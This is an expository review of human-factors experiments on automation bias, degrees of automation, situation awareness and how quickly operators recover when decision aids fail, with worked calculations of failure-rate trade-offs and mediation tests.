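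Reasons helped in the first convoy experiment and hurt here, most likely because of what they let people check. RoboLeader named a danger, and the commander reported in a message whether that danger had cleared, so participants could compare the two. In the traffic task, the location of the disruption was wrong, but the reason described only the type of disruption. Knowing that there had been an accident didn't help anyone see that it was on another road. Harbarth and colleagues suggest that such details may have drawn people's attention away from the map, or that people may follow advice more readily when it comes with any explanation, but they tested neither idea. The tasks also differed in other ways. For example, the people supervising convoys were much busier.

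The harm also extends to experts and specialized tasks. *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021) reports that explanations worsened automation bias among people supervising small drones. In one scenario, five experts wrongly accepted a drone's actions, believing there was a person in the scene when there was not.

People were also poor judges of their own behaviour. In the traffic experiment, 88% said that they had not trusted the AI blindly. The group given reasons for the AI's advice said they were less inclined to hand work over to an AI, yet they followed more of its wrong advice. A company would therefore learn little by asking its drivers whether they check the route program.

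### What a right to refuse is worth

The pilots, convoy supervisors and people choosing traffic routes could all reject the advice, but many accepted bad advice anyway. Being able to reject advice helps only if people examine the part that is wrong. Several of Layton's pilots focused on the turbulence along the western route when the danger was in the storms beside the eastern one.

This weakens the case for decision support and the consent level as safeguards, since a driver can enter or approve a suggested route without comparing it with the others. None of these experiments compared the two levels directly, so they don't show whether either is safer when the advice is wrong.

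A designer could instead have the driver pick a route before the program displays its own. Any disagreement would then give the driver a reason to look again. Harbarth and colleagues describe related work by Buçinca and colleagues (2021), who tested features that make people stop and think before accepting an AI's answer. These features reduced overreliance more than explanations did. However, people tended to trust and prefer the systems that took less effort to use, even when they performed worse with them, so drivers may resist a feature like this.

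### When following the advice pays

Layton and colleagues acknowledge that people also plan badly without automated advice, and they call the extreme argument for keeping people involved a "straw man". In their second case, a flight from Oakland to Joliet could pass north or south of a storm. The storm looked smaller to the south, but that route had headwinds. Four of the ten sketchers went south, which took about eight minutes longer and used about 3% more fuel. Three of the sketchers had not looked at the wind map. Of the 20 pilots who could get a route from the computer, 19 went north. Even in the case with the poor suggestion, one sketcher went all the way around the eastern side of the weather and used 24% more fuel than the western route required.

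Rejecting advice also leads to errors when most of it is good. In the traffic experiment, people followed 80% of the right recommendations and 46% of the wrong ones, which gives about 14 correct choices out of 19. Following every recommendation would have given 15. Neither that experiment nor the convoy ones included a group without advice, so they can't show whether the advice improved people's decisions overall.

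How much scepticism is worthwhile depends on how often the advice is wrong and how serious the mistakes are. Suppose a route program is right on 90 trips out of 100. Compared with the driver's own choice, following it saves four minutes when it is right and loses seven when it is wrong. A driver who always follows it saves 360 minutes and loses 70, for a net gain of 290. A more sceptical driver who catches every error but also rejects a quarter of the good advice gains only 270.

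If each wrong route added an hour instead, the trusting driver would lose 240 minutes over the 100 trips, while the sceptical one would still gain 270. A route between two growing thunderstorms is like this second example. Layton and colleagues chose their third case because the program handled it badly, so we can't tell from their experiment how often pilots would meet one like it.

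## How large is the cost of a higher degree of automation when it fails?

Few experiments test the same people both when a decision aid gives wrong advice and when it shuts down. Manzey and colleagues did so in the first experiment of their 2012 paper. They compared aids at three degrees of automation, so their results show how much each increase in automation helped while the aid worked and how much it hurt once the aid failed.

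### Three aids in a space capsule

Fifty-six engineering students supervised a simulation of the life-support system in a space capsule. Nine kinds of fault, such as a blocked valve or a defective sensor, could disrupt the oxygen or nitrogen supply. When an alarm came on, the student had to work out the cause, order the right repair and control the affected supply by hand during the 60-second repair. Students also had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click an icon whenever it appeared.

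After a training session of four and a half hours, Manzey and colleagues randomly assigned the students to four groups of 14. One group always worked manually. The other three each had an aid:

- **Diagnosis:** the aid named the fault and left the rest to the student.
- **Diagnosis and action list:** the aid also listed what to do, and the student did it.
- **Diagnosis and execution:** the aid also carried out the actions once the student had agreed, which puts it at the consent level.

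All participants worked by hand for the first of five 40-minute blocks. The aids were on for the next three blocks and diagnosed 18 faults correctly before misdiagnosing one. The last block had no aids.

| Measure | Diagnosis | Diagnosis and action list | Diagnosis and execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to identify a fault, with the aid | 28.3 s | 28.5 s | 20.9 s |
| Time the oxygen level was out of range during faults, with the aid | 142.5 s | 137.6 s | 103.1 s |
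| Students who followed the wrong diagnosis | 6 of 14 | 7 of 14 | 5 of 14 |
| Control of the oxygen level by hand, last block against first | Better | Better | Slightly worse |

Students whose aid carried out the actions identified faults seven or eight seconds sooner than the other two groups, although all three aids gave the same diagnoses. They gained this time by accepting the diagnosis sooner. On the most complex faults, they were also more likely to skip the tests that would have confirmed the diagnosis.

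Even so, about as many of them followed the aid's wrong diagnosis as in the other two groups with aids, while 13 of the 14 students working manually identified that fault correctly. Having an aid therefore made a correct diagnosis much less likely when the aid was wrong, but the degree of automation made no clear difference. With groups of 14, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

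Checking the readings didn't always help, either. Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to reject it. Students who caught the error spent longer than usual on the readings that didn't fit the diagnosis, while those who missed it spent no longer than usual on each reading.

After the aids were removed, none of the three groups was significantly worse at diagnosing faults than at the start. Students who had used the first two aids also controlled the oxygen level better than in the first block, as expected after hours of practice. Only the group whose aid had carried out the actions failed to improve at this, the skill the aid had taken over. Manzey and colleagues call the evidence weak. The effect appeared on only one of three measures, after they had merged the other two groups, and was barely significant. That measure also covers a whole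 40-minute block, so it reflects lost practice more than confusion in the first seconds of a takeover.

### Eighteen experiments in one ranking

In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend a 2014 meta-analysis that three of them published with Huiyang Li. It tested the idea that people do better with a higher degree of automation while it works, and worse when it fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the higher the trees are, the harder they fall.

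The meta-analysis covered 18 experiments that compared at least two degrees of automation. They included the 1995 route-choice experiment and the experiments with the moving boxes and the space capsule. Other tasks included air traffic control, supervising drones and operating a robotic arm. In 14 of the 18 experiments, the participants were students.

Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the group used ranks, from manual work up to the highest degree of automation. The systems compared in each experiment had a clear order.

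They ranked the results too. Two conditions received different ranks if they differed significantly and shared a rank if they did not. For each experiment, the group then calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between two rankings that runs from −1 to +1. When no two conditions have the same degree of automation, the formula is

τ = (A − B) / √(N × U)

where N is the number of pairs of conditions, and U is the number of pairs whose results differ. A counts the pairs in which the higher degree of automation had the higher result, and B counts those in which it had the lower one.

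The three aids in the space capsule can be compared in three pairs. After the shutdown, the first two aids tied and the third was worse than both, so τ = (0 − 2) / √(3 × 2) = −0.82.

The 1995 experiment scored −0.84 for both awareness and recovery. Its five levels of automation make ten pairs. If three levels tie and the more automated level does worse in each of the other seven pairs, the score is −7 / √(10 × 7) = −0.84.

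The implications for design depend on which three levels tied. If they were the three intermediate levels, full automation was clearly the worst. But Manzey and colleagues write that the greatest loss in decision time occurred at the consent level, which would fit a tie between consent, veto and full automation. In that case, decision support was the only form of automation with a smaller loss, and asking for the driver's approval had no measurable benefit.

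The group averaged tau over all the experiments that had measured each outcome:

| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau | One-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 | < 0.001 |
| Performance on a second task while the automation worked | 8 | +0.29 | 0.042 |
| Self-rated workload | 12 | −0.24 | 0.056 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 0.049 |
| Performance by hand after the automation failed | 9 | −0.34 | 0.031 |

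The cost after a failure is less certain than the benefit in routine work, which is the most solid of these results. Five of the nine experiments found a cost, and the tests were one-sided, meaning they checked only for an effect in the expected direction. Two-sided tests would roughly double the p-values, to about 0.06 for recovery and 0.10 for awareness.

A designer also can't use tau to estimate how much worse people do when a more automated system fails, because it measures only how consistently they did worse with more automation. A significant delay of two seconds counts as much as one of two minutes, and in an experiment with only two conditions, any significant difference scores +1 or −1. But a small experiment that misses a real difference scores zero, so the averages may understate how consistent the pattern is.

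Awareness had the least evidence relative to its importance, as seven of the 18 experiments did not measure it. As the degree of automation increased, awareness fell in five of the other 11 experiments, did not change in four and rose in two, both by Endsley and Kaber.

Even in these 11, participants were not always asked what they knew. The group also treated some errors as signs of poor awareness, such as following wrong advice or failing to respond when the automation gave no alert. The space-capsule experiment scored −0.71 for awareness, although Manzey and colleagues never quizzed its participants. Part of the apparent fall in awareness may therefore reflect less checking of the automation. The group also advises caution about the link between lost awareness and poor recovery because there were so few data.

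### Between analysing and choosing

The group also looked for conditions that increased the loss of performance after a failure. Expertise, practice time, the number of tasks and display design made no visible difference. The clear difference came with the step from automation that analyses information to automation that selects an action. In the six experiments that compared systems on either side of that step, the average tau rose from +0.51 to +0.68 for routine performance and fell from −0.34 to −0.90 for performance after a failure.

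Their explanation draws on the generation effect, the finding that people better remember material they produced themselves. A driver who has to pick a road is therefore more likely to remember the delays and the growing queue. The group concluded that where recovery is a serious concern, people should keep some role in both choosing and carrying out actions. They rejected the simpler rule that a medium degree of automation is best, because they saw no degree up to which automation brought benefits without drawbacks.

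The evidence for the figure of −0.90 is weaker than it looks. Only two of the six experiments measured how well people performed by hand after a failure, and Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch ran both. In one of them, the space-capsule experiment, crossing the line meant adding a list of actions to the diagnosis. This did not measurably worsen performance after a failure, but having the aid also carry out the actions did. This fits the moving-boxes experiment, in which people recovered better if they had helped to carry out the actions, and it suggests that the line might belong between recommending actions and carrying them out.

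The group's line is easier to defend when the automation gives wrong information than when it stops. Manzey and colleagues describe an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in which pilots had to deal with ice forming on the wings or the tail. One aid identified where the ice was, and another also recommended what to do. When the information was wrong, pilots did worse with either aid than with none, and worst with the aid that gave recommendations. Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) found something similar in a military command task, where wrong advice reduced decision accuracy most when the aid had named a single best option. Designers therefore have some reason to limit automation to analysis if they are mainly worried about bad advice, and more reason to let people carry out the actions if they are mainly worried about a shutdown.

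### Twelve seconds in air traffic control

In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) measured the cost in seconds, with much larger groups. At the University of Western Australia, 204 students controlled simulated air traffic for three half-hour sessions. They had to spot pairs of aircraft at the same altitude that would come within five nautical miles of each other, then click on both aircraft to send one of them 1,000 feet higher.

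Griffiths and colleagues randomly assigned 102 students to each of two versions of a program that helped with this task. The version with the lower degree of automation highlighted every pair of aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths. Some of those pairs would pass at a safe distance, so the student still had to judge each one and act. The version with the higher degree resolved the real conflicts without the student's input. But both versions missed the same six of the 30 conflicts without any warning.

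Students with the higher degree of automation took 12.1 seconds longer on average to resolve the missed conflicts (d = 0.46). The effect size d is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual times, so that spread must have been about 26 seconds. If the times followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen student from the higher-degree group would be slower than one from the other group about 63% of the time. The test result implies that the true difference is probably between about 5 and 19 seconds.

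An aircraft flying at 510 knots, a typical airliner speed, covers 1.7 nautical miles in 12.1 seconds, about a third of the separation the students had to maintain.

The groups did not differ significantly in how many of the missed conflicts they resolved (p = 0.14). But students with the lower degree of automation raised more false alarms (d = 0.63). They may have been faster partly because they were more ready to intervene, which would catch real conflicts sooner but also produce more false alarms. In the simulation, a false alarm only set off a warning sound. A real controller who kept moving aircraft unnecessarily would disrupt traffic and might create new conflicts.

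None of the students worked by hand throughout the main sessions, so the 12.1 seconds are the time lost with a higher degree of automation compared with a lower one, not compared with manual work. The experiment also had no condition between highlighting and acting, so it can't show whether people lose the time when a program starts to choose or when it starts to carry out the choice, which the meta-analysis also left unsettled.

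Griffiths and colleagues also paused the task every three minutes and asked students to rate their workload, fatigue, trust and engagement from 1 to 10. Students with the higher degree of automation trusted it considerably more (d = 0.95), but their workload was not significantly lower (p = 0.08). Across both groups, students were 1.75 times less likely to resolve a missed conflict for each point their workload rose above their own average. They were 1.4 times less likely to do so for each one-point rise in fatigue, and 1.36 times more likely for each one-point rise in trust.

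These patterns may not be stable. *Return-to-Manual Performance can be Predicted Before Automation Fails* (2024) reports an earlier experiment by the same researchers, in which students with average or high trust responded more slowly after their trust had risen, and workload had no effect. Both experiments used the same higher-degree version of the program. Researchers therefore have a better idea of how much the higher degree harms performance on average after a failure than of who will be affected, or when.

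Another experiment at the university gives a reason to doubt that a lower degree of automation is safer. Its 192 participants had only highlighting, only automatic resolution, or both, and the automation failed only once.

| What people had | What failed | Share who missed the conflict, compared with the first row |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic resolution | Automatic resolution | (baseline) |
| Both | Automatic resolution only | 8 percentage points lower |
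| Both | Both | 15 points higher |
| Highlighting | Highlighting | 42 points higher |

People who had both highlighting and automatic resolution, and lost only the resolution, noticed the failure 23.6 seconds sooner than people who had never had highlighting. When the highlighting itself failed, many people never saw the conflict. They had apparently come to rely on colour to tell them where to look, so they paid little attention to aircraft pairs without it.

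The group ranks highlighting as a lower degree of automation than automatic resolution, so its failure should have done less harm. The results may differ because the experiments had different numbers of failures. Students in the experiment with six missed conflicts had several chances to learn that the highlighting was incomplete, and may have kept scanning the other aircraft. Nobody had that warning when there was only one failure. The 12.1 seconds may therefore apply mainly to people who already know that their automation misses things.

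Students in a simplified simulation may also differ from professionals in a real control room. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) found no such trade-off when expert operators did realistic tasks in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear plant's control room.

Wickens and colleagues reply that this was not a proper test. The program that guided operators through their procedures kept working, and a valve in the plant failed instead. A more capable program might well help people deal with a broken valve. The study also had only eight crews in each condition, too few to rule out a real cost. The objection about the valve is strong, but it leaves the meta-analysis without support from studies of real operators in complex settings, a gap that Wickens and colleagues concede was an obvious drawback.

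### How often must the automation fail before advice is quicker?

Suppose full automation saves d seconds on each routine decision compared with an expert system that only gives advice, and costs r extra seconds each time it fails. (This d is a time, not the effect size.) Both systems fail on the same share of decisions, p. On average, full automation then saves

(1 − p) × d − p × r

seconds per decision. This is zero when p = d / (d + r). Advice is quicker on average only if the failure rate is higher than that.

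With d = 4 and r = 16, the threshold is 4 / 20, or 20%. The totals over 100 decisions are as follows.

| Failures | Seconds saved | Seconds lost | Result for full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95 × 4 = 380 | 5 × 16 = 80 | 300 s quicker |
| 20 | 80 × 4 = 320 | 20 × 16 = 320 | No difference |
| 30 | 70 × 4 = 280 | 30 × 16 = 480 | 200 s slower |

With full automation, the loss from each failure is four times the gain from each success, so the two balance if the program fails on one decision in five. Few designers would install a program that unreliable, so by this measure full automation is nearly always better.

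The experiment by Griffiths and colleagues had a failure rate of exactly 20%. Six missed conflicts at 12.1 seconds each add up to about 73 seconds. To make up for that, the higher degree of automation had to save only about three seconds on each of the 24 conflicts it resolved. Griffiths and colleagues did not measure how long students with highlighting took to resolve those 24, but judging whether two aircraft will come too close and then clicking on both could easily take longer than three seconds.

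The risk of an accident can make a lower degree of automation the better choice. If a pilot has ten seconds to avoid another aircraft, a 16-second delay when the automation fails is too long, even if the automation saved four seconds on each earlier decision.

To include accidents in the formula, let a be the extra chance of an accident each time full automation fails, and let H be the number of lost seconds that would be as bad as one accident. The threshold becomes

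p = d / (d + r + a × H).

Suppose that one failure in 1,000 leads to an accident that would not have happened with advice, and that an accident is as bad as losing four million seconds, or about 46 days. Then a × H is 4,000, and the threshold drops from 20% to 4 / 4,020, or about 0.1%. Someone who considers an accident a hundred times worse would prefer advice if the program failed more than once in 100,000 decisions. In both cases the 16 seconds barely affect the threshold, which depends almost entirely on a and H.

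This reasoning favours advice only if people have more accidents after full automation fails than after advice fails. In the experiment with a single failure, people who relied on highlighting missed the conflict far more often than people who relied on automatic resolution. If missed conflicts led to collisions, *a* would be negative there, and the lower degree of automation would be more dangerous. A full calculation would also count the mistakes people make while the automation is working. In the space capsule experiment, students without an aid misdiagnosed about 9% of the faults during the three blocks in which the aided groups diagnosed almost all of the routine faults correctly.

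Experiments of this size can't measure *a*. The 102 students with the higher degree of automation faced a total of 612 missed conflicts. An extra risk of one accident per 1,000 failures would, on average, have caused fewer than one accident in those 612 failures. In the example, though, that risk lowers the acceptable failure rate from one in five to one in a thousand.

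## Why does awareness fall, and does its loss explain slow recovery?

The idea that automation slows recovery by making people less aware combines two causal claims. Experimenters can test the first, that automation lowers awareness, by assigning people to different levels of automation. The second, that low awareness slows recovery, is harder to establish because experimenters can't assign people a level of awareness in the same way.

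### Three explanations for the loss

Endsley and Kiris considered three reasons why awareness might fall. People might watch less carefully, they might receive information passively instead of working with it, or the automation might change the feedback they get.

The first explanation combines poor vigilance, a failure to keep watching for rare events, with complacency. A complacent driver looks at the traffic display less often and misses the growing queue at the bridge. Perception and understanding should therefore both fall, because drivers can't work out what a delay means if they haven't seen it.

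If passive processing causes awareness to fall, the driver still sees the delays but doesn't compare the routes, because the program does that. Automation should therefore reduce the driver's understanding but not their perception.

The effect of changed feedback depends on what the automation hides. In 1992 an Airbus A320 crashed while approaching Strasbourg. Slides from SA Technologies suggest that the crew may have entered a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute when they meant an angle of 3.3 degrees. At 150 knots, that angle would have meant descending at only about 880 feet per minute. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) adds that the unit appeared on the selection button but not on the display. The changed-feedback explanation predicts that people will fail to perceive whatever the automation hides and misunderstand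 anything that depends on it, but will lose no awareness if the display stays the same.

Endsley and Kiris concluded that passive processing was the most likely cause of the fall in awareness. Endsley later reported that people using automation had still perceived the basic information but understood it less well, as this explanation predicts.

The pattern is suggestive, but it doesn't rule out lapses of vigilance. Questions about understanding are often harder, so a small drop in attention might affect only the answers to those questions. For example, nearly everyone might be able to report the delay on the motorway when only half can say which route is quickest. Complacency can also make people think less about information while still looking at it as much, and it is then hard to distinguish from passive processing.

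Two experiments on other tasks support the idea that seeing information is not enough. In the space-capsule experiment, most of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to reject it. In the hedge-maze experiment, people who followed someone else's path learned less about how the places connected than people who chose the same path themselves.

### Fuel pumps and gauges

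Meghan Carmody and Jonathan Gluckman, of the US Naval Air Warfare Center, had already studied which kind of awareness automation reduces, and they expected it to depend on the task. Their paper appears in *The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) Program*, a collection edited by Morrison (1993).

Volunteers did three tasks at once: tracking, watching four engine gauges and managing fuel. The gauge task had one fixed rule, which was to press a key whenever a pointer left its normal range. The fuel task kept changing because pumps sometimes failed, and whether switching on a pump helped depended on the fuel levels and on which other pumps were working. Carmody and Gluckman predicted that automating the gauge task would mainly harm perception, while automating the fuel task would mainly harm understanding.

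Sixteen people answered SAGAT questions after the simulation stopped without warning. They understood the fuel task less well when the computer managed the fuel than when it monitored the gauges, but the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.06). Their perception of the fuel task did not change significantly.

People perceived the gauges less well when the computer had been monitoring them, but only if they had to remember the normal range instead of seeing it marked by a red line. The people who had to remember the range also understood the gauges less well.

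These results suggest that more than one explanation could be right, depending on the task. The fuel result fits passive processing, and the gauge result fits less careful watching. But the evidence is thin. Gouraud and colleagues overstate it when they cite the study as showing heavy losses of understanding in complex tasks, because the result narrowly missed significance in a group of 16.

A separate group of 16 people took a recovery test. The computer did one task for 20 minutes and then stopped without warning, leaving people to do everything by hand for ten minutes. They managed the fuel worse than in sessions that were manual throughout, although the difference was significant only in the last five minutes. Their performance on the gauges was not significantly worse.

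Recovery was therefore worse on the task where understanding seemed to fall. But Morrison's collection cannot show whether the people who understood least also recovered worst, because one group answered the questions and another dealt with the failure.

### When the mind wanders

People who don't need to control a task may start thinking about something else. Gouraud and colleagues cite studies in which this mind wandering took up 24% to 60% of people's time. In an experiment by Casner and Schooler, pilots flew an approach to landing in a simulator and reported at set times what they were thinking about. When there was more automation and they had nothing to do, they were more likely to think about unrelated matters instead of planning the rest of the flight.

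Mind wandering could link less careful watching to poor understanding. Smallwood and colleagues proposed that people who miss a few details form a poorer picture of the situation, which makes them pay less attention and miss more. A driver who overlooks the first sign of a queue may see no reason to keep checking the bridge. By the time of the failure, a small lapse in perception could have become a large loss of understanding. Comparing the two kinds of SAGAT score would then not reliably show whether the loss began with inattention or with passive processing.

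However, an experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) suggests that attention sometimes goes to other work rather than to daydreaming. Participants caught over 70% of engine faults when they monitored the engines themselves. When a computer monitored the engines while participants also tracked a target and managed fuel, they caught far fewer of the faults the computer missed. When supervising the computer was their only task, they did not get worse. If idle people are the most likely to daydream, participants with only one task should have missed faults too.

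Gouraud and colleagues suggest that complacency may free attention that then drifts to unrelated thoughts. They also acknowledge that mind wandering could instead make people more easily complacent. Asking pilots what they are thinking about can show that the two occur together, but not which came first.

### Can a better display replace taking part?

If awareness falls because automation hides information, designers should be able to restore awareness with a better display, without giving operators more say in decisions. Researchers call a system transparent when it displays what it is doing, why, and what it will do next. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviewed 17 experiments on transparency, about half on military tasks.

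Van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed experiments on system transparency and found promising effects on awareness and performance, with no added workload, when people responded to a system's proposals or supervised it. They did not extend this conclusion to people who only monitored the system, whose role is closest to that of a driver under full automation. The evidence is therefore weakest for the people who would most need a display's help. The experiments also compared higher and lower levels of transparency. Such comparisons can show that a display helps, but not that it can replace taking part in the task.

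In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025) gave 24 US Army aviators four simultaneous tasks, including tracking a target and managing fuel. A program estimated each pilot's workload and used the estimate to determine when the computer should take over a task or hand it back. In the voluntary sessions, the program suggested the change and the pilot decided, much as with decision support, while in the forced sessions the program made the change itself. In half of the sessions, a panel also displayed the estimated workload and the thresholds that triggered a change. Every pilot worked under all four combinations, in varying order.

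The average SAGAT scores, from 0 to 1, were as follows.

| Type of question | Forced, no panel | Voluntary, no panel | Forced, with panel | Voluntary, with panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Understanding | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Projection | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |

Showing pilots the program's reasons on a panel did not make up for leaving them out of the decision. Pilots understood the situation best when they decided for themselves without the panel, and worst when the program decided and the panel was on. Taking part in the decision slightly lowered their perception, so their better understanding did not come from noticing more. This is good evidence for passive processing as an explanation for the loss of understanding.

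Some of the benefit may come from the questions, though. One asked which tasks the computer had done in the previous round. A pilot who had switched the automation on would remember that without necessarily understanding the fuel system any better.

The panel's other effects are hard to interpret. Vogl and colleagues write in their summary that pilots were better at projecting what would happen next without the panel, but their averages show the reverse. They also conclude that the panel raised workload, although pilots' workload ratings hardly differed. Two measures behind that conclusion, multitasking and responding to warning lights, were on average better with the panel. Their advice to hide the panel by default therefore has weaker support than their advice to let pilots decide. The experiment also didn't test recovery from a failure, so it can't show whether the extra understanding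 would have helped.

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, did include failures. They tested 48 drivers in a simulated, partly automated car that sometimes failed to detect a hazard and gave no warning. Some drivers had no added display. The others saw coloured boxes on the windscreen around the objects the car had detected, a line along its planned path, or both. When the car missed a pedestrian, the pedestrian had no box or the line ran straight through them, so an attentive driver could spot the mistake.

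The boxes raised drivers' ratings of their own awareness by 0.61 points on a seven-point scale, compared with no display. Adding the planned path to the boxes lowered the ratings, perhaps because drivers had too much to look at. The planned path also raised trust, with or without the boxes. Greater trust is a doubtful benefit when the car is about to fail to detect a pedestrian. In the traffic-map experiment, people who received reasons for the advice followed more of the wrong recommendations.

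Better displays can therefore supply missing information, but there is little evidence that they can make up for taking people out of the decision. Wang and colleagues did not test this, because every driver in their study had the same level of automation.

### Testing whether awareness is the link

To find out whether low awareness causes slow recovery, researchers use a mediation test. It divides the total effect of automation into a part that passes through awareness and a part that does not:

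total effect = direct effect + a × b

Here *a* is the effect of automation on awareness, and *b* is the effect of awareness on recovery among people using the same kind of automation.

Suppose drivers under full automation take 12 seconds longer to choose a route after a failure than drivers with decision support, and answer two fewer awareness questions correctly. Suppose that, among drivers at the same level of automation, each additional correct answer is associated with a choice three seconds faster. Lower awareness then accounts for 2 × 3 = 6 of the 12 seconds, and something else must account for the other six.

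Random assignment makes the estimate of *a*, the effect of automation on awareness, trustworthy, but not the estimate of *b*, the effect of awareness on recovery. If quick thinkers both know more about the situation and choose faster, the estimate of *b* will be too large. Researchers also have to measure awareness before the recovery, in the same people. Endsley and Kaber measured the two in separate trials, and the levels of automation at which operators understood the situation best were not those at which they recovered best.

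*Effects of Automation Types on Air Traffic Controller Situation Awareness and Performance* (Sethumadhavan, 2009) compared four types of automation, which gathered information, analysed it, selected actions or carried them out. When the automation became unreliable, people took longer to detect an upcoming collision with the other three types than with the type that only gathered information. Awareness mediated this difference, and people with lower awareness performed worse.

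This supports the second claim more directly than the 1995 experiment did, but it concerns noticing a danger. Spotting a collision depends largely on knowing where the aircraft are and where they are heading, so a strong link is unsurprising. When an expert system visibly stops, the driver already knows there is a problem and has to choose a route, and awareness may matter less for that.

Wang and colleagues also ran a mediation test, in which *b* was 0.512. This gives the following effects on whether drivers took over successfully, compared with having no display. The last column is the sum of the previous two, and the effects are in the statistical model's units.

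| Display | Effect on awareness (a) | Effect through awareness (a × b) | Direct effect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes around detected objects | 0.840 | 0.431 | 0.009 | 0.440 |
| Planned path | 0.638 | 0.327 | −0.342 | −0.015 |
| Both | 0.409 | 0.209 | −0.018 | 0.191 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the displays helped mainly by raising awareness, because the effects through awareness were significant for all three displays and none of the direct effects were. That is plausible for the boxes. For the planned path, the direct effect and the effect through awareness almost cancel out, so there is no sign that the display improved takeovers. The direct effect is very uncertain, and the true total effect could be well above or below zero.

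A bigger problem is that drivers rated their awareness after each event, when they knew how it had ended. A driver who has just avoided a pedestrian will probably feel more aware than a driver who has just hit one. Success may therefore have raised the ratings, which would produce the same statistics even if awareness had not helped.

The experiment with the Army aviators gives another reason to distrust such ratings. Letting the pilots decide greatly improved their SAGAT scores for understanding but had no significant effect on how they rated their own awareness.

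Even if the ratings were accurate, the effect on timing was small. For each additional point of awareness, drivers took control 0.16 seconds earlier, about the time a car at 50 km/h takes to travel two metres. By comparison, they took control more than a second later when something initially blocked their view of the hazard.

### Does SAGAT measure awareness or memory?

A mediation test also depends on a good measure of awareness. One objection to SAGAT is that it partly measures memory, because people answer with the display hidden and get no credit for knowing where to look. People also remember material better when they have worked with it themselves, so automation could lower SAGAT scores without making people much less able to cope when it fails.

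Endsley's reply cites tests in which people answered questions at different times after the simulation stopped. Their recall showed no apparent loss even after five or six minutes. This suggests that the scores don't depend on short-term memories that disappear with the display. Endsley also regards awareness as knowledge that people hold in their heads and use to decide where to look next, so a test of it has to hide the display.

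The reply addresses forgetting during the test well, but not the case of a driver who can look things up. Leaving the display on and timing the answers is more useful for that case. Dao and colleagues did this with airline pilots and found that automation slowed their answers without making them less accurate.

The objection matters most for questions about perception. The driver can read the motorway delay from the traffic display at any time, but has to work out that the river road will be the slowest route by the time the car reaches the fork. A driver who has not worked this out before the failure must do so afterwards. Low scores for understanding and projection are therefore better evidence that recovery will be slow than low scores for perception are.

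### Other reasons for a slow recovery

Even a fully aware driver might recover slowly, because Endsley and Kiris list loss of skill separately from loss of awareness. A driver who hasn't compared routes for a year may know every delay and still be slow to choose a route. Lost skill should slow people until they have practised again, while a lack of awareness should matter less once they have studied the display.

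Switching tasks also takes time. Someone who has been watching a program or answering a phone has to put that aside, remember the goal and find the controls. This should slow people down only briefly, even when they know exactly when the handover happens.

Surprise is another possible cause. Sarter and colleagues call it "automation surprise" when a system behaves differently from what its operator expects. People may then spend time working out whether the program has failed, whether they pressed something by mistake, or whether the program is using information they don't have, before they can act. Surprise should do the most harm at the first failure and less once people expect further failures. The drivers in the simulator had practised with a silent failure before facing six more, so that experiment probably understates the effect of surprise.

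Five to ten minutes after the computer stopped in Carmody and Gluckman's fuel task, people still managed the fuel worse than in the manual sessions. The effects of surprise and switching should have passed by then, which suggests that they don't explain everything. Poor understanding could explain the worse performance, since a wrong decision about one pump affects the tanks for minutes afterwards. But people in the manual sessions were also better practised, because they had just spent 20 minutes managing the fuel themselves.
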